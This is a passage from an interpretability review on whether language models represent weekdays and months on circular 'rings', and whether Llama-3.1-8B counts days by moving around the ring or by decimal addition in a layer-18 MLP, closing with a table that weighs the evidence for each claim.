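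The conflict is about what the fitted curve represents. Wurgaft and colleagues call it "a core object in the model's representation", while Gupta and colleagues think the parts between the days have no meaning of their own. Gupta and colleagues' view is better supported for the ring at the day's name. The evidence is less clear for the answer ring, because the sentences about uncertain flights were statements. They don't show where the activation lies when the model is about to answer and two neighboring days are both likely answers. If such activations lie on the arc between the two days' averages, that part of the curve has a natural meaning as a mixture of answers.

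### Counting days with ordinary addition

A ring can count days by turning one seventh of a circle for each day. Small networks trained only on modular addition do something similar. Engels and colleagues found a clear circle for the answer in a late layer of Mistral, after subtracting what the starting day and the number of days explained separately. They therefore suggested that language models might also do something similar. But like the helix for sums, this circle doesn't show how the model computed the answer.

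Feucht and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by locating the computation before looking at its geometry. They used DAS to search each layer at the last token for small subspaces that carry the starting day, the number of days or the answer. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting day or the number of days between two prompts had the predicted effect more than 98% of the time. Right after that MLP, swapping the answer worked 98% of the time. So the model combines the two inputs in that MLP, several layers before a circle for the answer can be recovered at this position.

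Next, they swapped activations between tasks. If the model turns "six months after August" into 6 + 8, then inserting the result into an unrelated sum should make the model output 14. It did so in more than 60% of cases, counting those where it output the expected number plus 100. The insertion never made the model more likely to output a month. Prompts whose sums were 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both sums correspond to March and would have the same position on a ring of twelve months. They also inserted the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, and the model answered "February".

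This also reduces the concern that DAS can find directions the model doesn't use. A spurious direction might produce the outputs it was trained to produce, but would be unlikely to give correct sums in a different task.

The model reuses neurons across all the tasks. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP, about 0.2% of the total, that write to the subspace for sums. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the others lowered it only to 86%. Fifteen of the 28 also passed the threshold for weekdays. Their activity repeats with periods that suit decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10. One responds similarly to 06:00 and 16:00, which share a last digit but are 150° apart on a 24-hour clock. The model adds on circles for numbers rather than on the ring of weekdays.

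The evidence is messier for weekdays than for months. When Feucht and colleagues inserted the result of "three days after Friday" into a sum, they expected 3 + 5 = 8, with Monday as day 1. The model's outputs were consistently four higher, as if Monday were day 5. A single adjustable offset can't explain why a whole set of prompts lines up after the shift. But in another experiment that steered the decimal circles directly, the best numbering made Saturday 0 and Monday 2. That experiment also needed changes ten times the normal radius and failed on some prompts. The researchers say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

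The model's mistakes offer a separate clue. On a ring, passing from Sunday to Monday should be no harder than any other step. These are the model's accuracies, with Monday and January as 1:

| Sum of start and interval | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Within the first cycle | 95% | 100% |
| In the second cycle | 88% | 68% |
| In the third cycle | 25% | 31% |

For months, crossing the end of the year clearly lowers performance, which fits a model that adds first and then converts the result. For weekdays, the first crossing lowers it by only seven points. The steep drop after that involves intervals of more than a week, which might be difficult for any method.

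Addition in layer 18 is consistent with the early interventions by Engels and colleagues. Moving the activation from Monday's point on the ring to Thursday's changes the day that enters the sum, and therefore the answer. The ring can supply this input even if the model does the addition elsewhere. It might also play a part when the model converts the sum back into a day, since the answer ring appears at around that stage. Feucht and colleagues did not analyze this conversion, and they did not study other models or questions that count backward.

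The table sets out the evidence on each claim about the ring.

| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against, or missing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The days lie in cyclic order | SAE clusters found without labels; shortest tour in the full space; several models | Text statistics can explain it; roundness and exact spacing carry little weight | Holds, probably inherited |
| The ring carries which day the prompt names | Engels and colleagues changed answers by setting only the position on the circle | Seven separate points in a plane would give the same result | Holds for the models tested |
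| Positions between the days have meaning | Wurgaft and colleagues got smooth, ordered changes in layer 28; time of day causes small shifts | Gupta and colleagues found steps in layer 2, no effect on the predicted hour, and no systematic use of the gaps in web text | Unsupported for the named day; open for mixtures of neighboring answers |
| The model counts days by moving around the ring | The ring supplies the starting day; a circle for the answer appears in late layers | Feucht and colleagues traced the sum to decimal addition in layer 18, before that circle appears; the numbering of weekdays remains unclear | Unlikely in Llama-3.1-8B; open in other models |
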